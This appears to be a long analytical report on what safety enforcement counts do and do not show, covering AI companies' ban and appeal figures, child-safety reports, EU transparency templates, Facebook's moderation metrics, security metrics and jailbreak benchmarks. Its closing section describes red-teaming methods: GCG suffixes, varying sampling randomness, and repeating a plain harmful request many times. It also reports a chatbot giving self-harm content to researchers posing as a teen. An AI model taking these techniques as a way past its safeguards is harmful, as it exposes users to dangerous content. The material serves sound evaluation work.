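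The data give neither reading much support, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of all bans, which would be the false-ban rate if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, or higher if innocent users were less likely to appeal than other banned users or Anthropic rejected valid appeals.

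It isn't obvious how the majority of banned users, who don't appeal, differ from those who do. Someone with months of work in an account has a strong reason to appeal, while someone with an empty free account can open another. Appealing also takes some effort, since users have to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that many users claimed to have been filling in the form for months without result. On the other hand, users who did break the rules lose nothing by appealing.

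That article is mainly about a company that lost more than 60 accounts at once in April 2026 and later got them back, apparently because the ban was a false positive. One successful appeal could therefore restore dozens of accounts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it would count that as one overturned ban or one per account.

Companies can also correct mistakes without any appeal. OpenAI wrongly suspended a large group of accounts on July 5, 2026 and then restored them together. *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a reply to one user that suggests OpenAI had processed some appeals before it restored the accounts. If OpenAI rejected those appeals, its records would show those mistaken suspensions as correct bans.

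The change in these counts over time is more informative than their level. Between the last two half-years, bans rose 7.9-fold, appeals 7.7-fold and successful appeals 25-fold. If most of the ten million extra bans had fallen on bots and throwaway accounts, whose bans nobody would appeal, appeals should have risen much less than bans. The similar increases are mild evidence against that explanation, the most reassuring one for the jump in bans.

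Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The mix of bans may also have shifted towards reasons that are easier to disprove, since it is much easier for users to show where they live than to show that a conversation was innocent. Readers can't tell from the published figures which of these happened, but a threefold rise in the success rate is a good reason to ask Anthropic.

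### Child-safety reports

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material and related offences to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse. OpenAI sent 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Both totals depend on what the companies look for and how many people use their services, so OpenAI's total being 8.4 times as large doesn't mean ChatGPT is 8.4 times as dangerous for children.

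Anthropic breaks its total down by detector. *Hash matching* produced 12,614 of the reports. The software reduces each uploaded image to a short code and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. A match is strong evidence, but the method can't find new images. A classifier that looks for new material produced 2,018 reports. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. These categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unaccounted for.

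The number of hash matches depends on how many images people upload, how many of those the company checks, and how many codes are in the database. Anthropic's count rose quickly, from 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024 to 613, then 5,005, and then the 15,079 reports. Until mid-2025 the company described only hash matching, and it first mentioned classifiers in the edition that reported the 5,005.

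Most of that rise probably came from more uploads, wider scanning or a larger hash database, rather than from the new detector. Hash matching alone accounted for 84% of the reports in 2026. Those reports number about twenty times the total from a year earlier, when hash matching was the only method Anthropic described. The comparison is rough because Anthropic switched from counting pieces to counting reports.

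OpenAI's system covers more kinds of material. In its EU filing for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it scans every image and video uploaded to its consumer services, using both hash matching and classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A human moderator checks what the classifiers find before the company reports it. OpenAI also reports requests for abuse material, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a reposted news article. Anthropic says its detectors look for material that users upload, so its total might omit typed requests that OpenAI would report.

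ChatGPT is also much bigger. TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that it has more than a billion weekly users and that OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. For the six months to October 2025, Anthropic declared only that its EU figure was "well below" 45 million. If figures from different periods are comparable, ChatGPT had at least three and a half times as many users there. There is no matching worldwide figure for Claude. If ChatGPT has 8.4 times as many users as Claude, the two services generate the same number of reports per user. If it has more, Claude has the higher rate.

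A high total can also reflect a company that looks hard. One that scanned nothing would have almost nothing to report.

### Rejected images before the 2024 election

OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the November 2024 US presidential election. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse images of any real person, so the figure would include harmless jokes as well as attempted forgeries. OpenAI did not report how many such requests succeeded, or how many people made the rejected ones.

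*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested image generators at the same time. The researchers started from 200 news headlines about eight politicians. They had a language model turn each headline into a request for a photograph, then write a reworded version of the request. They sent the same 400 requests to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week for 18 weeks, for a total of 7,200 requests per company. OpenAI blocked 17.0%, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none.

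The 17% block rate makes OpenAI's safeguards look weaker than they were. OpenAI also rewrote requests before passing them to its image model, DALL·E 3, and only 1% of the rewritten versions still contained a politician's name. A request for a picture of Tim Walz campaigning became a request for a picture of an unnamed male politician campaigning. The user got an image, and the log would contain no block, but the safeguard had largely worked. The researchers used OpenAI's developer interface, not ChatGPT, so we can't use their block rate to work out what share of ChatGPT's requests the 250,000 represents.

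Stability AI's results are a rare case in which the number of blocks changed while the requests stayed identical from week to week. The company blocked almost nothing until late October. Then its block rate rose 85-fold in a single week, to about 64%, and stayed high until two weeks after the election. The whole rise came from the filter. A reader who saw only a published count of blocked election images could easily have mistaken it for a wave of attempted deepfakes.

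The filters were also inconsistent. When OpenAI blocked one version of a request, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time. Across all the companies, only three requests were blocked in every one of the 18 weeks. A user who reworded a blocked request or tried it again a week later would often have got an image, though usually one without the politician's name.

These percentages don't measure recall, because many of the requests were for harmless scenes such as a rally or a speech. Two 2024 audits by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, came closer to measuring misses because their requests were specifically for misleading election images. According to Greene and colleagues, one audit focused on the image generator Midjourney and obtained misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in roughly half of its evaluations. They also point out that the CCDH audits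 used few requests and tested at only one point in time. Testing only once is a serious limitation given Stability AI's sudden change, because a test in mid-October and another a week or two later would have led to opposite conclusions about the company.

### The European template

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies within its scope to report how much content they removed and the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Voluntary counts usually leave out accuracy and error rates. Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 sets out a common template for these reports. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, companies must break their figures down by type of content, country and month, and give the number of notices from users, the time they took to respond, and the number of complaints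 that led them to reverse a decision.

The European Commission argues that the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues in an analysis that the template can fix only some of the faults of earlier reports and may create new ones. The first reports to use the template came from services including the big social platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems with consistency and completeness in all eight that they checked for *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

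Chatbots fit the template even less well, because its categories suit services where users post things for others to see. On those services the company can remove a post and the author can complain, but there is no post to remove when a filter stops a chatbot's answer.

OpenAI's filing for 2024, which predates the template, has a heading for "accuracy and possible rate of error". Under it, OpenAI describes its human reviewers' training and reports that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test, but it gives no error rate.

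The 42% is a relative improvement in the area under the precision–recall curve. A classifier gives each item a score, and the company acts on items that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but usually also more harmless ones. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the area under it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.60 to 0.85 or from 0.20 to 0.28, and those would be very different filters. Even the area itself wouldn't show how many mistakes the filter makes in use, because that depends on the threshold OpenAI chose and the share of traffic that is harmful.

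For 2025, OpenAI filed spreadsheets in the new format. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account, it records two actions for one item. It files warnings under suspensions of service because it had to place them in one of the template's categories, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access.

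The response times can also mislead. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports and a median of one hour, and two others have a single report each, at 50 and 60 hours. The category's median would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI handled at least half of the reports within about an hour. According to the letter, figures may not be comparable across services or periods.

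Anthropic's filing under the EU's Digital Services Act covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview of the filing, notes that the template is not always suitable for a service like Claude. The data include web addresses that an outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions, but leave out moderation of the parts of Claude.ai that the Act doesn't cover. The filing's totals therefore don't measure how often Anthropic's filters act.

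Outsiders can test some of these figures. In September 2025, CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported it through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, but a median response time that covered only answered reports would not show this kind of failure at all.

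Better data on ChatGPT may come soon. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine, which brings heavier duties starting four months later. According to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, these include a public report twice a year, an annual independent audit and access to internal data for approved researchers. The audits and data access matter most here because outsiders could use them to examine a sample of what the filters let through.

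### What the counts are good for

Published counts are useful for some purposes, such as estimating a company's workload. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each takes a reviewer ten minutes, six months of appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or about 75 people working full time. Ten reviewers would have been enough half a year earlier. A company that faced this increase without hiring or automating its reviews would be deciding appeals very hastily.

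Counts can also show that a kind of abuse exists. A detector with few false alarms gives a minimum for how often the abuse occurs, however much it misses, and hash matching has very few false alarms. Anthropic's 12,614 reports from hash matching are good evidence that people upload known abuse images to Claude thousands of times in half a year. Even with no denominator, we can conclude that the problem is real and that a company without such a detector would miss it.

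Publishing these counts also makes companies easier to hold to account. Anthropic publishes the success rate of appeals and its stated grounds for bans in every edition. Without that, outsiders could not see that the rate tripled and the grounds widened. Child-safety totals are easier to check than ban totals because NCMEC receives the reports and could contradict a company that exaggerated, while no outside body receives a record of each ban.

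The most ambitious use of a count is as an early warning, which works only if the company keeps its method stable or measures the effect of changing it. Anthropic could measure that effect by applying last period's detection rules to a sample of this period's accounts. If the old rules would have produced 3 million bans in early 2026, for example, growth and abuse would account for about a twofold rise, and new rules and better detection for the remaining factor of nearly four. The number of accounts opened in each period would then help separate growth from abuse.

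## What content moderation and security learned from similar counts

Social media companies published enforcement counts years before AI companies did, so critics have had longer to find their faults. Facebook released its first counts in 2018, and leaked documents, outside researchers and the company's own executives have since provided much evidence about what the numbers leave out. Security teams have counted blocked attacks even longer, and a few researchers have checked whether more protective activity is associated with fewer break-ins.

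### Facebook's three measures

Facebook reports three main figures for the kinds of content it forbids. The closest to a block count is *content actioned*, the number of items that Facebook removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, sets out intricate counting rules in *Content actioned*. Facebook counts the removal of a post with four photos as five items, one for each photo and one for the post, while Instagram counts it as one. When Facebook disables an account, the account's posts count only if Facebook also acted on them individually.

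Meta warns readers not to treat this count as a measure of effectiveness. In its example, spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times, and Facebook detects the link and removes every copy. The count jumps by 10 million because the spam was crude and easy to find. It may then fall sharply in the next period even if detection has improved. The count also doesn't show how many people saw each copy.

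The *proactive rate* is the share of actioned items that Facebook found before a user reported them:

proactive rate = items Facebook found first / all items actioned

*Prevalence* here is the share of all content views that are views of forbidden content. Facebook estimates it by labeling the content in a sample of views and calculating how much of it broke the rules. Because Facebook samples views and not posts, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to turn up than a post with one. Facebook compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. It lists four reasons why people see forbidden content: Facebook finds it too late, takes time to review it, reviews it and wrongly leaves it up, or never detects it.

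*How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, published with the first figures, explains the reasoning behind this measure. In it, Schultz, then the company's vice president of analytics, defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views times the harm per view. Facebook could count views, but it could not calculate how many views of a nude photo do as much harm as one view of terrorist propaganda. It therefore reported prevalence separately for each category and left out the harm per view.

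### How 97% and 3% could both be right

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech is the share of the posts it acted on that it found before users reported them. The rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook began reporting on hate speech to over 97% by October 2021. It doesn't measure how much of all hate speech Facebook catches, because the calculation leaves out hateful posts that neither Facebook nor any user flagged.

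Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts on Facebook in a year. Facebook's systems find 2,360 of them, and staff remove another 7,640 after complaints. Facebook has removed 10% of the hateful posts, and its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its systems found, is 23.6%. A few years later, users publish another 100,000, of which the systems find 4,850 and staff remove only 150 after complaints. The proactive rate has roughly quadrupled to 97%, but Facebook has removed only 5% of the hateful posts, half the earlier share.

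These numbers are invented, but Facebook did reduce the role of complaints. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents, reports that in about 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that led users to complain less. Both changes would raise the proactive rate even if the software found no more posts.

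The same documents contained estimates of how much the software was catching. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of all views of hate speech. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

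The leaked figures are roughly the software's recall, weighted by views, while the 97% is a share of what Facebook removed, so they don't contradict each other. The leaked figures may be too low. If the engineers counted only views that happened, a post the software deleted before anyone saw it would add nothing, and a perfect filter would score zero. But even if the true share was five times the higher estimate, three-quarters of hate speech by views would have escaped automatic removal.

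Facebook replied within hours with *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, in which Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He agreed with the critics that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but argued that removals were the wrong thing to look at. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when it is confident, because people who describe or condemn hate speech often use the same words as people who spread it. It shows less certain cases to fewer users instead. Rosen preferred to look at prevalence, the share of content views that are views of hate speech. It had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. He didn't offer a competing estimate of the share of hate speech removed.

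Rosen was right that prevalence reflects Facebook's hiding of posts from most users, which a count of removals leaves out. But prevalence can be low even if the filter works badly, because most of what people see on Facebook was never hateful. If automatic removal prevented 5% of hate-speech views, switching it off would raise prevalence only from 0.05% to about 0.053%.

The press sometimes confused these figures. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI removed more than 97% of hateful or dangerous content. Rosen had claimed that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, the company found more than 97% before users reported it.

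Meta has also changed how it calculates the proactive rate, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*. Until late 2022, a removal could count as proactive even if a user reported the post after the software detected it. Now it counts only if Facebook finds the post and acts on it before anyone reports it. A year later Meta stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation, although the software was no better at finding them. In the second quarter of 2023, the published number of fake accounts removed rose because Meta had changed its accounting to fit the longer appeal period under EU law.

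### Posts removed after people had read them

Removing a post does little good if nearly everyone who was going to see it already has. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) measured how often this happened on the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers. It covered about 2 million posts from December 14, 2020 to January 15, 2021, a period that includes the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook doesn't list the posts it removes, so the researchers checked each day for posts that had vanished since the day before, and found 10,811.

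The researchers couldn't see how many people had viewed each post, so they used engagement, the total of reactions, shares and top-level comments. To predict how much more engagement a removed post would have received, they looked at how engagement grew on surviving posts from the same page. They tested this method by treating 10,000 posts that were still up as if they had been deleted. The predicted total was within 3.2% of the real one for ordinary posts and within 4.5% for viral ones.

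In the three weeks before January 4, 3,843 posts disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours. News posts on Facebook got 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours, so the removals prevented only 21.2% of the engagement the posts would have received. Sixty-one viral posts accounted for 45% of all engagement with removed posts, and these typically stayed up three hours longer than the rest.

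From January 12, six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts as well. Removals rose from 183 a day in the earlier period to 575, so enforcement would have appeared to triple if measured by takedowns. But the share of engagement prevented fell to 14.9%, and was 0.6% for posts that had been up for more than 30 hours.

The study criticises Meta for publishing counts of removed posts without reporting how long the posts stayed up or how many people saw them. It recommends reporting both, along with the share of the posts' likely audience that never saw them.

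The 21.2% may understate what Facebook achieved overall, because the researchers could not see posts that Facebook blocked before publication and probably missed many that it removed within a few hours, which would be its most effective removals. They also couldn't be sure who had deleted a post. NCMEC, for example, had taken down 185 of its own posts, as it routinely does when missing children are found. But those deletions came much later than most others, which supports the researchers' view that Facebook made most of the removals.

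For AI companies, the lesson about timing applies mainly to bans. Usually only the user reads a chatbot's answer, and they read it immediately. A filter that withholds the answer keeps the user from seeing it, but a ban the next day can at most keep them from getting more answers. A count that combines blocks and bans doesn't show this difference.

### Objections to prevalence

Prevalence is the best of Facebook's three measures because it accounts for posts the company missed or removed late, but it depends on Facebook's own labels. The company writes the rules, chooses the sample and decides which posts in it broke the rules. In 2020 it stopped classifying certain "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and revised its earlier removal figures to match. A change like that could also lower prevalence even if users saw the same posts.

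Labelling mistakes have a large effect because violations are so rare. If the true prevalence is 0.05% and reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 2,000 as hate speech, the estimate doubles. The same concern applies to OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on automatic labels.

In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb describes a 2019 review in which Facebook let outside experts in statistics, criminology and governance examine its methods. They found all three measures reasonable and thought Facebook's system for checking its reviewers was well designed, if Facebook ran it as described. They compared prevalence to crime statistics, which cover victims, offenders and unreported crimes, and asked Facebook to add similar figures. Their 15 recommendations included publishing the accuracy of enforcement and breaking prevalence down by region.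 Facebook added figures on appeals and restored posts but rejected a few recommendations as infeasible.

The request for regional figures matters because an average can hide concentrated harm. Suppose everyone sees 200 posts a day. At a prevalence of 0.05%, each user would see one hateful post every ten days if exposure were evenly spread. Prevalence would still be 0.05% if all the hateful views went to 1% of users, but each of them would see ten hateful posts a day and everyone else would see none.

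Axios' *The mismeasure of misinformation* reports that researchers, including some at Facebook, kept finding that a fairly small number of users and groups spread the misinformation with the most impact. It also objects to Facebook's categories, which did not cover false claims about the election or Covid vaccines when US politicians were most worried about them. The categories also left out posts that came close to breaking a rule. A company can therefore report falling prevalence in every category it tracks while a new kind of abuse spreads.

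TikTok's EU filing for July to December 2025 shows about 112 million removals, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems made 93.8% of them without prior human review, and TikTok says 97.6% of the automated decisions were accurate.

The 97.6% figure measures precision. If it is correct, about 2.5 million of the roughly 105 million automated removals were mistakes. It does not measure recall, which depends on how many forbidden items there were. With about 102.5 million correct automated removals, TikTok's software would have caught 93% of forbidden items if there were 110 million of them, and 10% if there were a billion. The precision figure also depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If TikTok counted every removal that nobody successfully appealed as accurate, the figure would have the same weakness as a false-ban rate based on appeals.

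### Attacks blocked

Security products such as firewalls and email filters produce large counts of blocked attacks, and security specialists have long been sceptical of these counts. In Tenable's *Bruce Schneier on Security Metrics that Matter*, an interview from the 2015 Black Hat security conference, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that blocked attacks don't really measure how secure a company is. He worried that companies had so many metrics that they could tell any story they liked with them.

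Schneier preferred to measure whether the security team responds to serious incidents and how fast it closes them. This is more informative than a block count, but it misses break-ins the team hasn't noticed. He also admitted that there is no real way to measure how well a company would withstand something like the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Fruge, writing in SC Media, lists average response time as a vanity metric, since many quick, easy fixes can bring the average down while the dangerous problems remain. He would time only the fixes for weaknesses that an attacker could use to reach something important.

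The former Coinbase security chief, who pointed out that teams often have no other numbers, explains in Security Magazine that the alternatives require statistical skills most security teams have never needed. He considered Coinbase lucky to have a data scientist working with the team. He classes the number of incidents a team handles as "good to measure, not to optimize". It helps explain why staff are exhausted or missed their targets, but they can't control how many people attack them. He would hold them to their false-alarm rate instead, because they can control it. A block count belongs in the same class as the number of incidents, as something to track without treating a rise or fall as success.

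Governments have the same difficulty. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, criticised the country's cybersecurity strategy for having no measures of outcomes. The White House office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". *Counting the costs*, a report by the Atlantic Council think tank that recounts the exchange, notes that the strategy's implementation plan tracked only whether agencies had adopted and funded each policy. The report argues for measuring harm directly, through financial losses, disrupted services and physical damage, but acknowledges that the data would be incomplete because many victims don't report incidents and some never discover them.

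Even a careful count of attacks depends on the unit chosen, which can change the result by a factor of thousands. Suppose a script tries 1,000 common passwords on each of 500 accounts. The company could count this as 500,000 attacks, 500 attacks or one. On the same day, someone else sends the finance director a carefully written email with a malicious attachment, which is one attack by any of these methods. If the company blocks every password attempt but misses the email, it can report that it blocked 99.9998% of attacks by counting each password attempt, even though it let in one of its two attackers.

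One solution is to count incidents. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues define an incident as a group of attacks connected by their attackers, methods, aims, targets and timing. Counting this way takes much more work than reading a total off a firewall, and someone has to judge which attacks are connected. AI companies face the same choice when a program sends thousands of slightly different versions of one harmful request. If they count requests, that program could outweigh every other attacker in that month's total.

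### Whether protective activity prevents incidents

*Phishing* is the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open malicious links. Many employers train their staff to resist it, and they can easily count how many people took the training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training helped 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, resist phishing.

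The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, with a different version for each group. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error page. Across the study's ten emails, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group.

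The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer could therefore start with the vacation email, switch to the password email after a year of training and report a drop in clicks of more than 90%, even if the training had done nothing. The researchers could separate the two effects only because an untrained group received the same emails.

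Part of the explanation is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and employees completed only 24% of them. People in the interactive groups who finished a session were 19% less likely to click later than those who hadn't, but they chose to finish and may have been more careful to begin with.

The training also reached only people who had already clicked, which left out many who would click later. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, although only about 12.7% of recipients clicked on the average email. The result of a single test greatly understated the risk, as it does when someone makes repeated attempts against a filter.

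Ho and colleagues also studied the hospital's compulsory annual security course. In an average month, 84% of employees were up to date with it, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click on a fake email than those who had taken it long ago. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because nobody randomised the timing of the course, and the comparison would not detect a benefit that lasted for years. Earlier studies found that the benefits of such courses fade within months, though, so if the course helped, employees who had taken it recently should have clicked less often. Clicks on fake emails are a closer measure of harm than course attendance, but they are not real break-ins.

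Research on actual incidents has a different problem because firms with more protection often report more attacks. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed such studies in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). Simple comparisons had linked higher security spending, and even installing updates, to more break-ins. Once studies accounted for how exposed each organisation was and how much attackers wanted to get in, differences in security helped explain who suffered break-ins, especially when the studies measured security in several ways. But Woods and Böhme concluded that the available evidence couldn't show which specific measures reduce harm.

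Gandal and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect with a government survey of Israeli firms. Of the 993 firms in their analysis, 46% had dealt with an attack in the previous year, and firms with more precautions were more likely to have dealt with one. Many of these firms had probably bought the protection after an attack or because they were attractive targets.

To get around this, the researchers used a set of government security guidelines from 2017. Firms that had fully implemented the guidelines averaged 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey, compared with 14.7 for other firms. Of the firms that had fully implemented them, 42% had dealt with an attack, compared with 49% of the others. If the guidelines affected attacks only through those precautions, the difference in attacks that remains after adjusting for size, industry and use of online services must be due to the extra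 precautions. On this basis, adopting six basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk.

That is a very large effect for an average difference of about one precaution. Firms that followed the guidelines closely may also have been better managed in ways the survey didn't cover, in which case the estimate is too high. The survey also asked about attacks that firms had resisted, so a firm with better detection might report more of them. The study is decent evidence that precautions help, but much weaker evidence of how much they help.

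In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed a wider range of evidence, including insurers' reports and 18 studies of real organisations. They found that reducing the number of systems open to attack was the most effective measure, followed by installing security updates quickly. For one group of internet hosting companies, however, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

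Their most useful example for AI filters is *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app, in addition to a password. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. Yet when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven security measures across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may have applied it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients faced more capable attackers. Marsh's simple comparison could also be misleading. Both findings may well be right, because an attacker who is kept out of 99 accounts out of 100 may need only the one that remains, or may not need an account at all.

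They also explain why high scores on lists of known weaknesses can mislead. One study sampled 200 software vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 could affect its four imaginary firms. The UK government's basic security scheme fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they only ever exploit about 5% of known vulnerabilities. If the remaining 1.5% included the ones they preferred, the scheme would offer much less protection than its score implied.

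### A regulator tests a detection claim

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that screen people for weapons at the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceptive advertising. According to the complaint, Evolv had claimed that its AI-powered scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors. The scanners were in more than 800 schools.

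The FTC's evidence included both missed weapons and false alarms. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. That probably means the scanner was stopping about half of the people who had no weapon, since so few people carry weapons in a school that it would be impressive if only half of the alarms were false. At a school with 1,000 students, staff would have to check about 500 of them every morning. The FTC also alleged that the scanners regularly flagged laptops, binders and water bottles as weapons. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the complaint's argument that the term "weapons detection" was only marketing, since the product detects nothing but metal.

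Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, the BBC reported, so no court ruled on the allegations. The proposed order lets some schools cancel their contracts and bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' detection ability, false alarms or test results. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so Evolv can keep selling a scanner that misses knives as long as it doesn't mislead customers about how well the scanner works.

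Evolv's claim to detect all weapons was a claim of sufficiency in Herley's sense, so a single missed knife was enough to refute it. If Evolv had published only the number of weapons its scanners found, it would have made no claim about misses to test. Many customers seem to judge the scanners by that number anyway. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* notes that schools and venues remained satisfied and pointed to successful detections. Those detections may all be real, but a school usually learns about a missed weapon only if someone later finds or uses it.

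## Block rates and compliance percentages on fixed test sets

In a fixed test of an AI filter, the tester collects prompts, labels each one as harmful or harmless, and sends them all to the system. A judge grades the results, and the tester reports a rate. Because the tester chose the harmful prompts, anyone can measure recall on that set by counting, just as someone who carries 100 knives through a weapons scanner can count how many it missed.

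A block or compliance rate depends on the prompts, the system, the judge and how the tester calculates it. Of these, the system is the most likely to change without notice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, maintains a set of 542 biology prompts called BioTIER, ranging from topics it thinks models should refuse to ordinary questions they should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In the month to November 5, 2026, most models' scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

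The attacks and the judge can also differ between tests with the same name. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, which its creators wrapped in 16 attack methods and scored with their own judge. A widely used Stanford leaderboard sends the requests unaltered and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Two companies could therefore both report a "HarmBench score" from quite different tests.

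The same page marks the leaderboard's version as saturated, meaning that many systems score so high that the test barely distinguishes them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, dropped the moderation test WildGuardTest from one of its indexes for that reason in November 2026. A high score on a saturated test still rules out gross failure, but it's a poor reason to choose one filter over another.

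### When two attack success rates can be compared

Companies and researchers often use attack success rates (ASRs) to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons don't support those conclusions. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. To define that probability, a tester has to specify which answers count as harmful, what goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what attackers can do.

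They then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. *Measurement validity* requires each test to measure the probability it is supposed to measure. Their example of incoherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

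Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. They reported an attack success rate of 0.31 for GCG, which adds a string of characters to the request, and 0.89 for their own attack, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

For GCG, they generated and judged one answer per request. For their own attack, they sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is about 98%. The gap between 0.31 and 0.89 therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it generates as it runs.

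They also tested how much the settings mattered. With one answer per request, the attack success rate stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all of them. With 49 answers per request, it rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none before, and those small chances add up over 49 tries.

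Sending a plain request many times can be a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries for each, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests, the best jailbreak for 88%, and most of the others for less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each, with a setting that made its outputs very random, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little, but a jailbreak that succeeds for less than 60% of requests in about 50 tries may well be less effective than repeating the plain request.

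Testers can avoid this confusion by stating the unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its figure for chemical weapons as the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026 it listed 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are comparable, but they don't show the chance of a break within 50 attempts for either model.

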